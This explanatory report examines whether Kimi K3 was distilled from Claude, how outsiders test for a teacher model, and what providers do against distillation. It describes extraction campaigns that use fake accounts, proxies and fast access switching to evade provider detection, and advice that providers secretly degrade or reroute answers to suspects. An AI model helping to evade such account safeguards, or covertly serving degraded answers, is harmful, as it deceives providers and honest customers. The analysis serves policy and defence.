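Some American labs have also used rivals' outputs without permission. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget. Critics also point out that the accusers built their models from other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. These points affect whether the complaints are fair, but they don't make Anthropic's counts less likely to be accurate.

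If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through K2.5, even though Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. Inkling's abilities would then depend partly on compute that Moonshot and Anthropic used, so Thinking Machines' own compute would understate the total compute behind the model, as it might for a Chinese lab.

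## Can outsiders tell how much a model owes to distillation?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model learned from another company's model, but they have no reliable way to measure how much it gained. For example, US officials say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable publicly available model. But several researchers think Fable 5 contributed little or nothing, and some of them still believe K3 learned from older Claude models.

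### Did Moonshot have time to use Fable 5?

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, then withdraws it within days |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | White House adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| September | The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the accusation in their advisory |

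Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models, which could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. NDTV reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict, and of using others in Thailand. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs went into K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI later wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but did not say how much.

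Moonshot's side replied that there wasn't enough time for distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. Xian was counting from Fable 5's return on 1 July. The blogger ignacyr notes in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper* that the gap is 37 days if counted from Fable 5's first release.

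Moonshot almost certainly pretrained K3 before Fable 5 came out, given how many chips it would have needed to do so in the time afterward. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If Moonshot pretrained it on 32 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4, the run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 14 million chip-hours at the speed Wani and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chip. Moonshot would have needed roughly 40,000 H100s to finish in 15 days, or 16,000 to finish in 37.

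SFT is far quicker. Training K3 on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset, would take about 9,000 chip-hours, or nine hours on 1,000 chips. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's campaign ran at 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a lab could collect 20 billion tokens in about three days if each exchange had 10,000 tokens.

Moonshot could even have used text that other people had collected. Colville points out in *Moonshot, Revisited* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has public datasets whose owners market them as Fable 5 outputs for distillation. By 15 June, six days after the first release, a developer had published *Qwable v1*, a small model fine-tuned on one of these datasets.

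So Moonshot had time to use some Fable 5 data, but probably not to gain much from it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, because a lab still has so much work to do after SFT. An anonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that K3 was already in internal evaluation by April or May, which would make a large contribution even less likely, though nobody has confirmed this. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *On Kimi K3*, where he says Claude's contribution came "likely largely from Fable", but the only hint he offers is the timing of K3's release.

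The argument about time doesn't apply to older Claude models. Moonshot had months to use those, and Anthropic had accused it of collecting 3.4 million exchanges before Fable 5 existed.

### Why K3 called itself Claude

Soon after the launch, a screenshot spread in which K3 identified itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then repeatedly asked K3 who it was. The Insider reports that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

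*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, which also covers separate tests run at about the same time, reports that Greenblatt put the same questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls, 48 times each, and neither ever claimed to be Claude. With samples of that size, the true rate for either model could still be as high as about 6%. K3's answers also depended heavily on the wording, and most of its claims to be Claude came from one phrasing of the question.

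Greenblatt also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of a model's reply and the model continues from there. K3 then produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, the exact name a developer types to request one version of Claude. Claude models never give these identifiers for themselves, so K3 can't have learned this by copying how Claude introduces itself. Records of requests to Anthropic's API would contain the identifier next to each answer, so Moonshot may have trained on such records. But the identifier also appears in public code that uses that version of Claude. The date in the identifier, November 2025, fits Colville's summary that Greenblatt found traces of an older Claude model and not of Fable 5.

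In their own tests on 17 July, the persona researchers asked K3 who it was, and it said Claude in 4 of 10 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When they repeated the test on 20 July, K3 did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 runs. They suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A hidden instruction giving the model its correct name would have this effect without changing anything K3 had learned. An outsider who first asked K3 on 20 July would have found no sign of Claude.

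These answers are some evidence that K3 trained on text from Claude. They say very little about how much, for several reasons.

People post conversations with Claude online, publish articles it drafted and share datasets of its answers. K3's pretraining text reportedly runs to early 2026, so it could include a lot of this material even if nobody at Moonshot ever sent Claude a request. Greenblatt's controls suggest that ordinary web text doesn't usually make a model call itself Claude, since Qwen and GPT models also learn from the web. But those models may have had extra training on their own names. Many open-weight models used to call themselves ChatGPT, and labs now often train them not to.

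Models from labs that nobody suspects of large-scale copying also misidentify themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The behavior also isn't new at Moonshot, since *Some models don't identify with their official name* lists K2.5, which came out before Fable 5 existed, among the models that claim to be Claude.

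The subliminal-transfer researchers also found that a small amount of text can be enough to change which model a student claims to be. They collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and removed every answer that mentioned a model or a lab. Open models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway, seemingly because a model associates a way of writing with a name it learned in pretraining. Deleting the word "Claude" from the data therefore doesn't hide the teacher. The name a student gives also doesn't show how much it was distilled, since one that calls itself Claude may have been trained on a thousand of Claude's answers or a hundred million.

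This result also weakens one of Lambert's arguments. He thinks K3 and similar models say they are Claude because their developers found ways to extract Claude's reasoning tokens, and he thinks data without them would probably not produce the behaviour. But the experiment produced it using ordinary answers.

### Inherited style, opinions and weaknesses

A lab can filter names out of its data more easily than it can filter out habits, so some testers have looked for those. The persona researchers counted phrases in the replies of several models to the same scenarios, in which the model could gain something by lying:

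| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| Uses "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| Uses em dashes | 0% | 92% | 95% |

On these measures, K3 writes more like GPT-5.2 than like Claude. It almost never lied in the scenarios, but neither did Claude or GPT-5.2. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and call this part exploratory. They conclude that any Claude material in K3's training blended into its general manner as an assistant.

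Other comparisons point towards Claude. The researcher Jan Betley found that Claude gives a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the question is about investing in Anthropic, and that K3 does the same. Moonshot has no obvious reason to want its model to favour Anthropic, so this is better evidence of distillation than a shared vocabulary would be. thezvi, who quotes Betley, gives no figures for the size of the effect. One observer thought K3's reasoning traces followed Claude's pattern, for example by ending with decisions about formatting, but Greenblatt found their style closer to OpenAI's reasoning models.

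One user calculated the cross-entropy between many models' answers to the same benchmark questions. This measures how well the word patterns in one model's answers predict the text of another's, and a low value means that the two write alike. The user, who relied on Fable 5 for help with the statistics, called K3's result very suspicious. Similar writing has other causes, though. A reader of the persona study remarked that ChatGPT and Claude now choose the same visual designs and even the same word, "verdant", when a task involves the colour green.

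A student might also inherit gaps. Fable 5 refuses many requests about hacking, so a model that learned mostly from Fable 5 should be weak there. One security researcher found that K3 did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests. But K3 matched GPT-5.5 in another private test, and any weakness may be because Moonshot trained it little on security tasks. A copy also shouldn't outperform its teacher, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind comparisons by the evaluator Arena preferred K3's front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, to that of every leading US model, including Fable 5. Moonshot's own filtering or RL could explain that even if Claude was a teacher.

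### Tests designed to detect a teacher

Researchers have begun to replace these impressions with statistical tests. Each depends on information that outsiders may not have.

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text. In a common design, a secret key marks some of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Suppose half the tokens in ordinary text are favoured, and a student trained on watermarked text produces 53%. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, 530 favoured ones could easily be chance. In 10,000 tokens, 5,300 is six standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen without the watermark.

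This kind of counting works only where the contexts that trigger the watermark recur in the student's text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a different test. It calculates how training on the suspect's text, and on the teacher's, would change the parameters of a neutral third model. It then removes the part of the change that comes from the subject matter and checks whether the rest lines up better for the provider's real key than for a set of decoy keys. The real key would beat 99 decoys by luck 1 time in 100. The test can't help a provider that didn't watermark its text before someone collected it.

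In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) test for distillation without needing a watermark. They train two groups of small "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers. They then measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's traces and see which group it resembles. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter suspects, the test caught every distilled model at a threshold that would wrongly flag about one independent model in 50.

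The test would be much harder to run on K3. Moonshot has published K3's parameters, so anyone who can run the model can check how well it predicts a given text, but nobody can afford to train groups of shadow models with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic would also have to supply Claude's hidden traces. Even a model that wasn't distilled from Claude has trained on some of Claude's writing from the web, unlike the clean comparison group in the experiment.

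Other tests look for signs that a model was trained on particular examples. A model usually predicts its training text better than similar text it hasn't seen, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this to test whether a model was trained on another's outputs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks at the student's own answers. These contained far more tokens to which the student gave a probability close to 1 when the question was in the distillation data.

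Anthropic could use the same idea, because it has the prompts it attributes to Moonshot's accounts. If K3 answered those prompts with unusual certainty compared with similar prompts that nobody had sent, this would link the collected text to the finished model, which account records alone can't do. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since Moonshot could have trained on the same prompts with answers from its own models. Later RL might also weaken the signal.

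A positive result from any of these tests means that a teacher's text probably went into the model, but it doesn't show how much the model benefited. A few thousand examples could leave a clear trace without raising any benchmark score. The tests could also miss a teacher that mattered. If Moonshot used Claude only to grade K3's answers, K3 would have learned from Claude's judgements without training on Claude's text.

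### Measuring what the teacher added

To measure the gain, someone would have to train K3 again without the material from Claude but otherwise the same way, and compare the two models. They could start from the same pretrained model if the material was used only in SFT, but they would have to repeat the RL. Only Moonshot has the data and the intermediate versions of the model.

Even then, the answer would depend on what replaced Claude. A lab that lost access to Claude would train on outputs from its own models or the best open-weight ones instead. Its model would get worse only to the extent that Claude was a better teacher than the replacement. Lambert argues that open models are now so strong that labs have less need for the Claude and GPT APIs.

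Some labs say they train without a teacher. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) lists "capabilities should be learned, not inherited" as a design principle, but concedes that distillation is faster. Comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with K3 doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because their developers also differ in data, methods, chips and staff.

There are only guesses for K3 itself. The researcher Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, attributed 15% of its "outsized benchmark gains" to distilling Claude. He gave 3 points to imitating Claude's outputs and 12 to using frontier models to grade or select Moonshot's own data. He thought optimising for benchmarks, shallow generalisation and cheating on tests together explained 65%. These are shares of K3's unexpected success on benchmarks, so they don't imply that 15% of its ability came from Claude. Grading and selecting data, which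 make up most of his 15%, also leave few stylistic traces.

Greenblatt estimated that the quality of K3's pretraining alone was about eight months behind the frontier, while thezvi's median guess for the finished model is six months behind. If both are right, Moonshot's work after pretraining narrowed the gap by about two months, and distillation accounts for some of that. But the estimates are too rough to support a difference that small.

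Moonshot's own explanation is that design changes and "refined training and data recipes" let K3 turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. These figures are in the same range, so the gain could come from either Moonshot's changes or distillation. The two may also overlap, because a better "data recipe" could include text from Claude.

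Kratsios's claim about chips makes distillation's contribution even harder to estimate. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s, it had more compute than outsiders assumed, so less of K3's unexpected performance needs to be attributed to distillation. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says in The Decoder that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. He credits Moonshot's small, talented team and its research on RL, architecture and data with making up for much of its compute deficit.

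People who know the field well mostly doubt that distillation alone explains K3's performance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, put K3 level with the best public models of early 2026 and doesn't think distillation can explain that away. He had no obvious reason to play distillation down, since OpenAI accuses Chinese labs of it. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute also doubted that a lab could get so strong a model so soon after Fable 5 through distillation alone, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. These judgements make it very unlikely that K3 is merely a copy, but distillation may still have saved Moonshot a good deal of time and money.

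In the same article, Lambert argues that if distillation were enough, everyone would have a model like K3. Anthropic's counts support this. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and more than eight times as many to Alibaba, yet when K3 launched, no other open-weight model scored close to it. Access to Claude therefore doesn't explain why Moonshot did better than its Chinese rivals, but it could help explain why several Chinese labs are near the frontier.

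### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The broader claims about Chinese labs are hard to compare because one is about strategy and the other is about cause. The three agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of the six firms' development, and the US official claims that it is the main reason the gap narrowed.

Distillation is the core of a lab's development only if the lab's models would be much worse without it, and the effort the lab puts into collecting outputs can't show that. The evidence about K3, the agencies' most prominent example, points to very large-scale pretraining, a good deal of the lab's own engineering and an unknown amount of help from Claude.

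The official's claim that distillation is the main reason the gap shrank requires its effect to have grown, because Chinese labs were already distilling US models when the gap was wider. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert puts the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine, and thinks distillation is becoming less important as RL grows. If he is right about both, something else closed most of the gap. The counter-argument is that distillation campaigns have grown, since Anthropic attributed more exchanges to Alibaba alone in June than to the other three labs combined in February. Some of that rise may come from better detection by Anthropic, and the figures concern different companies.

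The insiders' description of distillation as one factor among several fits the evidence best, partly because it is vague enough to be true whether distillation saved a lab two weeks or six months. Saif Khan's estimate that the gap between American and Chinese labs could almost double without distillation is more useful because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. If he is right, distillation is a serious concern for American companies. But Chinese labs without it would still be no more than about a year behind, so most of what their models can do would come from something else.

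## What can model providers do to stop others distilling their models?

Providers can forbid distillation in their contracts, hide the most useful parts of their models' outputs, look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, and keep their best models off the market. Most of these measures also burden honest customers, and there is no public evidence that any of them stops a determined lab.

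### What the contracts forbid

Customers who buy access to a model through an API must accept the provider's terms, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid them to build competing models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* restricts the purpose for which a customer may use Claude, while OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 restricts what a customer may do with the answers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) is closer to Anthropic's.

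| Provider | What a customer may not do | Exceptions | Who owns the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, or help someone else do so | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | The customer, if it complies with the terms |
| OpenAI | Use answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products | Models that sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them; customising OpenAI's own models through its services | The customer |
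| Google | Use the API to develop models that compete with it, or try to extract or replicate Google's models | None listed | Google claims no ownership |

These clauses don't define competing. A bank that trains a small model on GPT's answers to sort its own emails is allowed to under OpenAI's first exception. A university that releases a small chatbot trained on the same answers might be in breach, even if it takes no customers from OpenAI. OpenAI's terms for individual users contain a similar ban and also forbid automated extraction of answers.

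All three companies also limit where customers can use their models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI can suspend a customer who uses its services outside the countries it supports, and it forbids customers from buying or selling API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. These rules are easier to enforce than the ban on training, because a provider can suspend an account for access from a forbidden location or through a reseller without proving what the customer did with the answers.

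None of the three companies is publicly known to have gone to court to enforce the ban on training. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that smaller model developers had faced no action either. Instead of suing, providers close accounts, and Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to two senators. Outsiders might also not know about a legal claim, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration, though both can still ask a court for an order to stop abuse.

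A claim for damages might not be worth much to Anthropic. Its terms exclude lost profits and limit most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a lab had paid $10 million for Claude's answers (the top of the price range estimated earlier for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns), Anthropic could recover at most $10 million under the contract, however much the answers were worth to the lab. A court might refuse to apply that limit to fraud, and OpenAI's agreement lifts its limits for wilful misconduct. Either company would first have to show that accounts in other people's names belonged to the lab, and that the lab trained a model on the answers collected through them.

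### Why a breach isn't necessarily theft

A provider would struggle to sue for copyright infringement because it has usually assigned its rights in the answers to the customer. OpenAI assigns all its rights, and the January 2026 version of its business terms keeps this clause, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to them. Anthropic assigns its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, so a lab that trained a rival on Claude's answers might not own them. But Anthropic may not hold a copyright in them either, because US law protects only works with a human author. Anthropic's own clause refers to its interest in the answers "if any".

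Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to customers around the world. Hidden reasoning traces fit the definition better. US federal trade secret law also allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering a product, though all three contracts forbid this. But lying about one's identity to get access could amount to fraud, so the fake accounts that Anthropic describes may be a stronger basis for a legal case than the training itself.

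A contract also binds only the people who accept it. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that because users own their outputs, they can publish them for others to train on, and OpenAI's restrictions don't apply to those others. This is a blogger's interpretation and not a court ruling, but OpenAI's agreement gives it some support. The agreement defines a customer's output as the answers to that customer's own requests, and excludes answers generated for other users. On a literal reading, a lab that trains on a public dataset of someone else's GPT answers isn't using its own output, so the ban doesn't clearly apply. Anthropic has the same problem with the public datasets of Fable 5's answers on Hugging Face.

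A congressional committee said the Chinese campaigns violated the companies' terms of service. ASIS International reports that the committee recommended new civil and criminal penalties, which suggests that it considered existing law too weak.

### Hiding the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so a provider can send the customer only the answer, or the answer with a summary of the trace. A lab distilling the model then doesn't get the intermediate steps that make traces such good training material. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly switched from showing Gemini's traces to hiding them. Hiding traces also stops customers from following the reasoning to find where an answer went wrong.

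Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when a provider removes the reasoning from its model's answers or changes them in other ways. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters, and the student was the company's older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion. The teacher answered 3,000 prompts in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on general subjects. For each of nine defences, Jiang applied the defence to the answers, trained a fresh copy of the student on the result, and tested it. The experiment assumed that the student's developer was as naive as possible, sending each prompt once and training on whatever came back.

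The table gives the results for the strongest version of each defence. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems, and MT-Bench has 80 conversations that another model marks out of 10. The last column shows how much the teacher's own scores fell, on average across the three tests, when Jiang applied the defence to its answers. This is a measure of how much the defence harms honest customers.

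| What the student trained on | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 68.4% | 94.5% | 8.04 | – |
| The teacher's full answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Answers that another model had freely reworded | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Answers of which 30% were deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
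| Final answers with the reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Only one defence, leaving out the reasoning, made a large difference to any score. The student trained on answers without reasoning got 31.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for the student trained on full answers. Jiang concludes that training on bare answers taught the student to skip steps it had previously worked through. Programming scores didn't fall, possibly because a program itself sets out the solution step by step.

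The result is less encouraging for providers than it looks. The student scored 68.4% before it was trained on anything from the teacher and 67.8% after training on the full answers, which is three fewer correct answers out of 500. The teacher's text had added nothing in mathematics, so there was no gain for the defence to prevent. The experiment does show that training on bare answers can damage a student, but a lab that saw its model drop to 31.4% would go back to the old version.

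A lab can use the teacher's final answers alone in other ways, such as checking the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning (RL). Jiang points out that a lab could recover part of what the defence removed by having the student generate its own reasoning, guided by those answers.

Jiang's defence was also much harsher than hiding a trace. The teacher ran with its reasoning mode off, so it had no separate trace to hide. The defence instead removed the worked solution that any customer would see and left only something like "42". This cut the teacher's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though deleting the working shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong. Jiang's program looked for markers such as an equals sign to find the final answer, so it may often have extracted the wrong text. If it did the same to the training data, the student learned from many wrong answers as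 well as from missing steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Jiang tested only one pair of models and one size of dataset, which limits the result further. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and share much of their pretraining, which Jiang thinks explains why the student had so little to learn. A student may also learn more easily from a related teacher's text, so a defence that failed here might work better between unrelated models, such as a Llama model learning from GPT. We can infer little from either possibility about a Chinese lab using Claude, a much stronger model from another company.

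Boizard and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is closer to what providers do, because it compared full reasoning traces with ordinary worked answers. Traces helped much more on open-ended mathematics than on general multiple-choice questions, so hiding them probably does make distillation less effective, mostly in mathematics and similar subjects.

That protection works only if the model doesn't write out its reasoning when asked. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and has since built tools to detect such requests.

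### Finding the accounts

Providers look for patterns across many requests. Jiang writes that a provider can't distinguish a distillation request from a legitimate one, which is true of a single request. Anthropic uses classifiers to spot requests typical of distillation, and compares the behaviour of large groups of accounts. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies' September advisory lists signs including accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and sudden changes in an account's identifying information.

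Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. Researchers running benchmarks and companies processing documents overnight are the most likely to look suspicious. Evidence that links accounts, such as a shared payment method, reduces these errors because unrelated customers seldom have such links.

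It is unclear how well detection works. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but hasn't said how many of the campaign's 13 million or more exchanges took place before it was detected. Anthropic described its improved defences in February 2026. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and was more than twice as large as MiniMax's. Better detection may be why Anthropic could count the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, but it didn't prevent them.

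Identity checks are meant to stop distillers from opening fake accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for its student, security research and startup programmes, which people running fake accounts abused most often. Its terms also require customers to help it verify who they are and what they use Claude for. Tighter checks burden the genuine students and small companies the programmes were designed for. Distillers can also avoid strict checks by buying access from a seller with weaker ones. Proxy networks spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude, so Anthropic may never deal with the final user.

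Identity checks matter mainly because they slow how quickly a network can replace its banned accounts. A ban achieves little if the network can replace the account within minutes. If each replacement needs a new identity that passes the check, the network shrinks unless it can find new identities as fast as it loses old ones. No provider has published figures that would show whether networks shrink in this way.

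Providers can also share information, because a lab that spreads its requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers share internet addresses, request volumes and timing patterns. American companies can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. The White House also plans to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to a memo seen by the Financial Times and reported by PC Gamer.

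Sharing has its own risk for honest customers, since a mistaken report from one company could lead several to cut off someone's access. But unlike the other measures, it also helps against other threats, because a proxy network that hides a distiller can also hide a criminal who wants help with hacking. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) recommended concentrating on steps that have this added benefit, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

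### Altered answers and weaker models

The advisory's most contentious recommendation is that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse training material. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses". According to Help Net Security, the agencies' suggestions include limiting how deeply the model reasons, reaching correct conclusions by different routes, making the style inconsistent, and sending a suspect's requests to a less capable model without telling them.

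The mildest of these, which leave the content correct, have the least evidence that they work. In Jiang's experiment, a student trained on thoroughly reworded answers did as well in mathematics and conversation as one trained on the originals. This isn't strong evidence that rewording fails, because the original answers had barely helped the student. Jiang's explanation is still plausible. A student should learn about as much from a reworded answer if it is correct and gives the same information.

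Deliberately wrong answers do more harm, but a lab copying the model can remove many of them with the automatic checks it already uses in mathematics and programming. Wrong answers on law or history are harder to spot. According to the advisory, Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

A provider can send suspected distillers to a weaker model without giving them false information, and a lab might not notice the switch for some time. The effect depends on how much the lab needed the strongest model. In Lambert's experience, the best teacher is often a smaller model, and in one set of pretraining experiments even teachers weaker than their students helped. A lab whose student model is well behind might lose little.

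The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs so that they reveal less about the model or data behind them. They acknowledge that stronger protection can make a model less accurate and useful. Jiang argues that generated text would need an impractically large amount of noise.

The harm to honest customers is worst when the provider keeps the changes secret. A company that loses access knows it has a problem, but one that unknowingly gets answers from a weaker model may put them into its products. In the earlier example, four out of five customers who got the worse service would be innocent. OpenAI promises in its agreement that its services will match their documentation when customers follow the rules, so a customer wrongly routed to a weaker model might have a claim against it. Secret changes could also spoil outside research, because testing a model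 involves repetitive, high-volume requests that look like distillation. The agencies therefore say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's responses change.

Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but it hasn't published how they work. Jiang examined nine defences and found none that did this, because the only one that clearly hurt the student model also made the teacher model's own answers worse.

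### Keeping the best models back

A provider could keep its strongest model out of its API and offer it only in its own products, or offer it only to customers it has vetted. Lambert describes restricting the model to the provider's own products as the natural course if distillation is really an extreme risk. A lab can also keep a model entirely to itself and use it to train the models it sells, and outsiders could then distill only those.

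Offering a model only through a company's own products limits distillation but doesn't prevent it. A chat application still shows its answers to the user, and the advisory alleges that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Even a short release can be enough for distillation. Within a week of Fable 5's launch, a developer published a small model trained on its answers. Restricting a model to vetted customers would be more effective, and could also show forecasters how much other labs depend on distilling it.

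Restricting access to prevent distillation can hurt a provider's own business. Lambert expects that no leading lab will give up its API soon, since other companies build their products on it, though he thinks price competition from Chinese models may push some companies that way. Toner warns that measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive. She also testified that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand AI's risks. Hidden reasoning and unreleased models raise the same concern, because outsiders can't examine them.

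### Is prevention practical?

Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation "seems almost impossible" when people can reach a model through many scattered accounts. As long as the best models have APIs, others will use them to train their own models. He expects restrictions on distillation to be much harder to enforce than restrictions on physical goods such as chips, and advises Anthropic to be selective about what it fights.

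He is also uneasy about the term "distillation attack", which makes a normal research method sound like fraud. He says nearly any synthetic data from a model one doesn't own could count as distillation. American academics and open-model developers used to worry a lot about whether using such data broke the providers' terms.

Anthropic and the three agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors who use fake accounts and proxies to take abilities they would otherwise have to develop themselves. That distinction is reasonable, but it isn't in Anthropic's contract. A university lab that pays under its own name and trains a competing model on Claude's answers without approval breaks the same clause as a lab with thousands of fake accounts. In practice, providers seem to tolerate open use like the university lab's and pursue the labs with fake accounts,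 so an honest developer has to rely on the providers' restraint.

Lambert denies that preventing distillation is practical, but Anthropic claims only that its defences make distillation "harder to execute and easier to identify". Whether the defences are worthwhile depends on how much text a lab needs. DeepSeek used only a few thousand examples in R1's first stage of supervised fine-tuning, and no detection system is likely to stop a lab from collecting that many.

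Providers can more easily slow the collection of larger datasets. At the pace of the campaign attributed to Alibaba, a lab could collect a dataset the size of Olmo 3's in about three days. If bans and identity checks left it with 1,000 accounts instead of 25,000, the same work would take 11 weeks. The lab could send more requests from each account, but unusually heavy use is one of the signs providers look for.

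## How do government limits on compute change the use of distillation?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly so that Chinese labs will have less compute and therefore weaker models. But a lab that can't get enough chips may rely more on distillation, and the past relationship between compute and capability would then be a poor guide for forecasters estimating the effect of the restrictions.

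### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. Governments were using statistical relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships depend on how people behave, which changes when policy changes.

The usual example is inflation. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might have concluded that it could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when people didn't expect the new policy.

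A lab that loses access to chips could offset part of the loss by distilling more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 from distillation, so its models are as good as those of a lab that has 150 units and doesn't distil. Export controls then halve its compute. A forecaster who assumes the gain stays at 1.5 expects the lab to perform like one with 75 units. But if the lab collects more of a rival's answers and its gain rises to 2, it performs like one with 100, so the controls reduce its effective compute by a third instead of half. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured how the gain responds to a shortage.

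Distillation becomes a better bargain when chips are scarce because the price of a rival's output doesn't depend on the lab's access to chips. At $25 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier, $10 million buys 400 billion tokens. The same money would rent about 1.4 million hours on Nvidia B300 chips at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour given in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If controls doubled that rental price for a Chinese lab, $10 million would buy only about 700,000 hours but still 400 billion tokens.

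A rival's model is also easier to reach than smuggled chips. The chips have to cross a border, and the buyer needs a building and a large power supply to run them. A lab can reach a rival's model through a reseller with only an internet connection. This fits Lambert's view that restrictions on distillation are harder to enforce than restrictions on chips.

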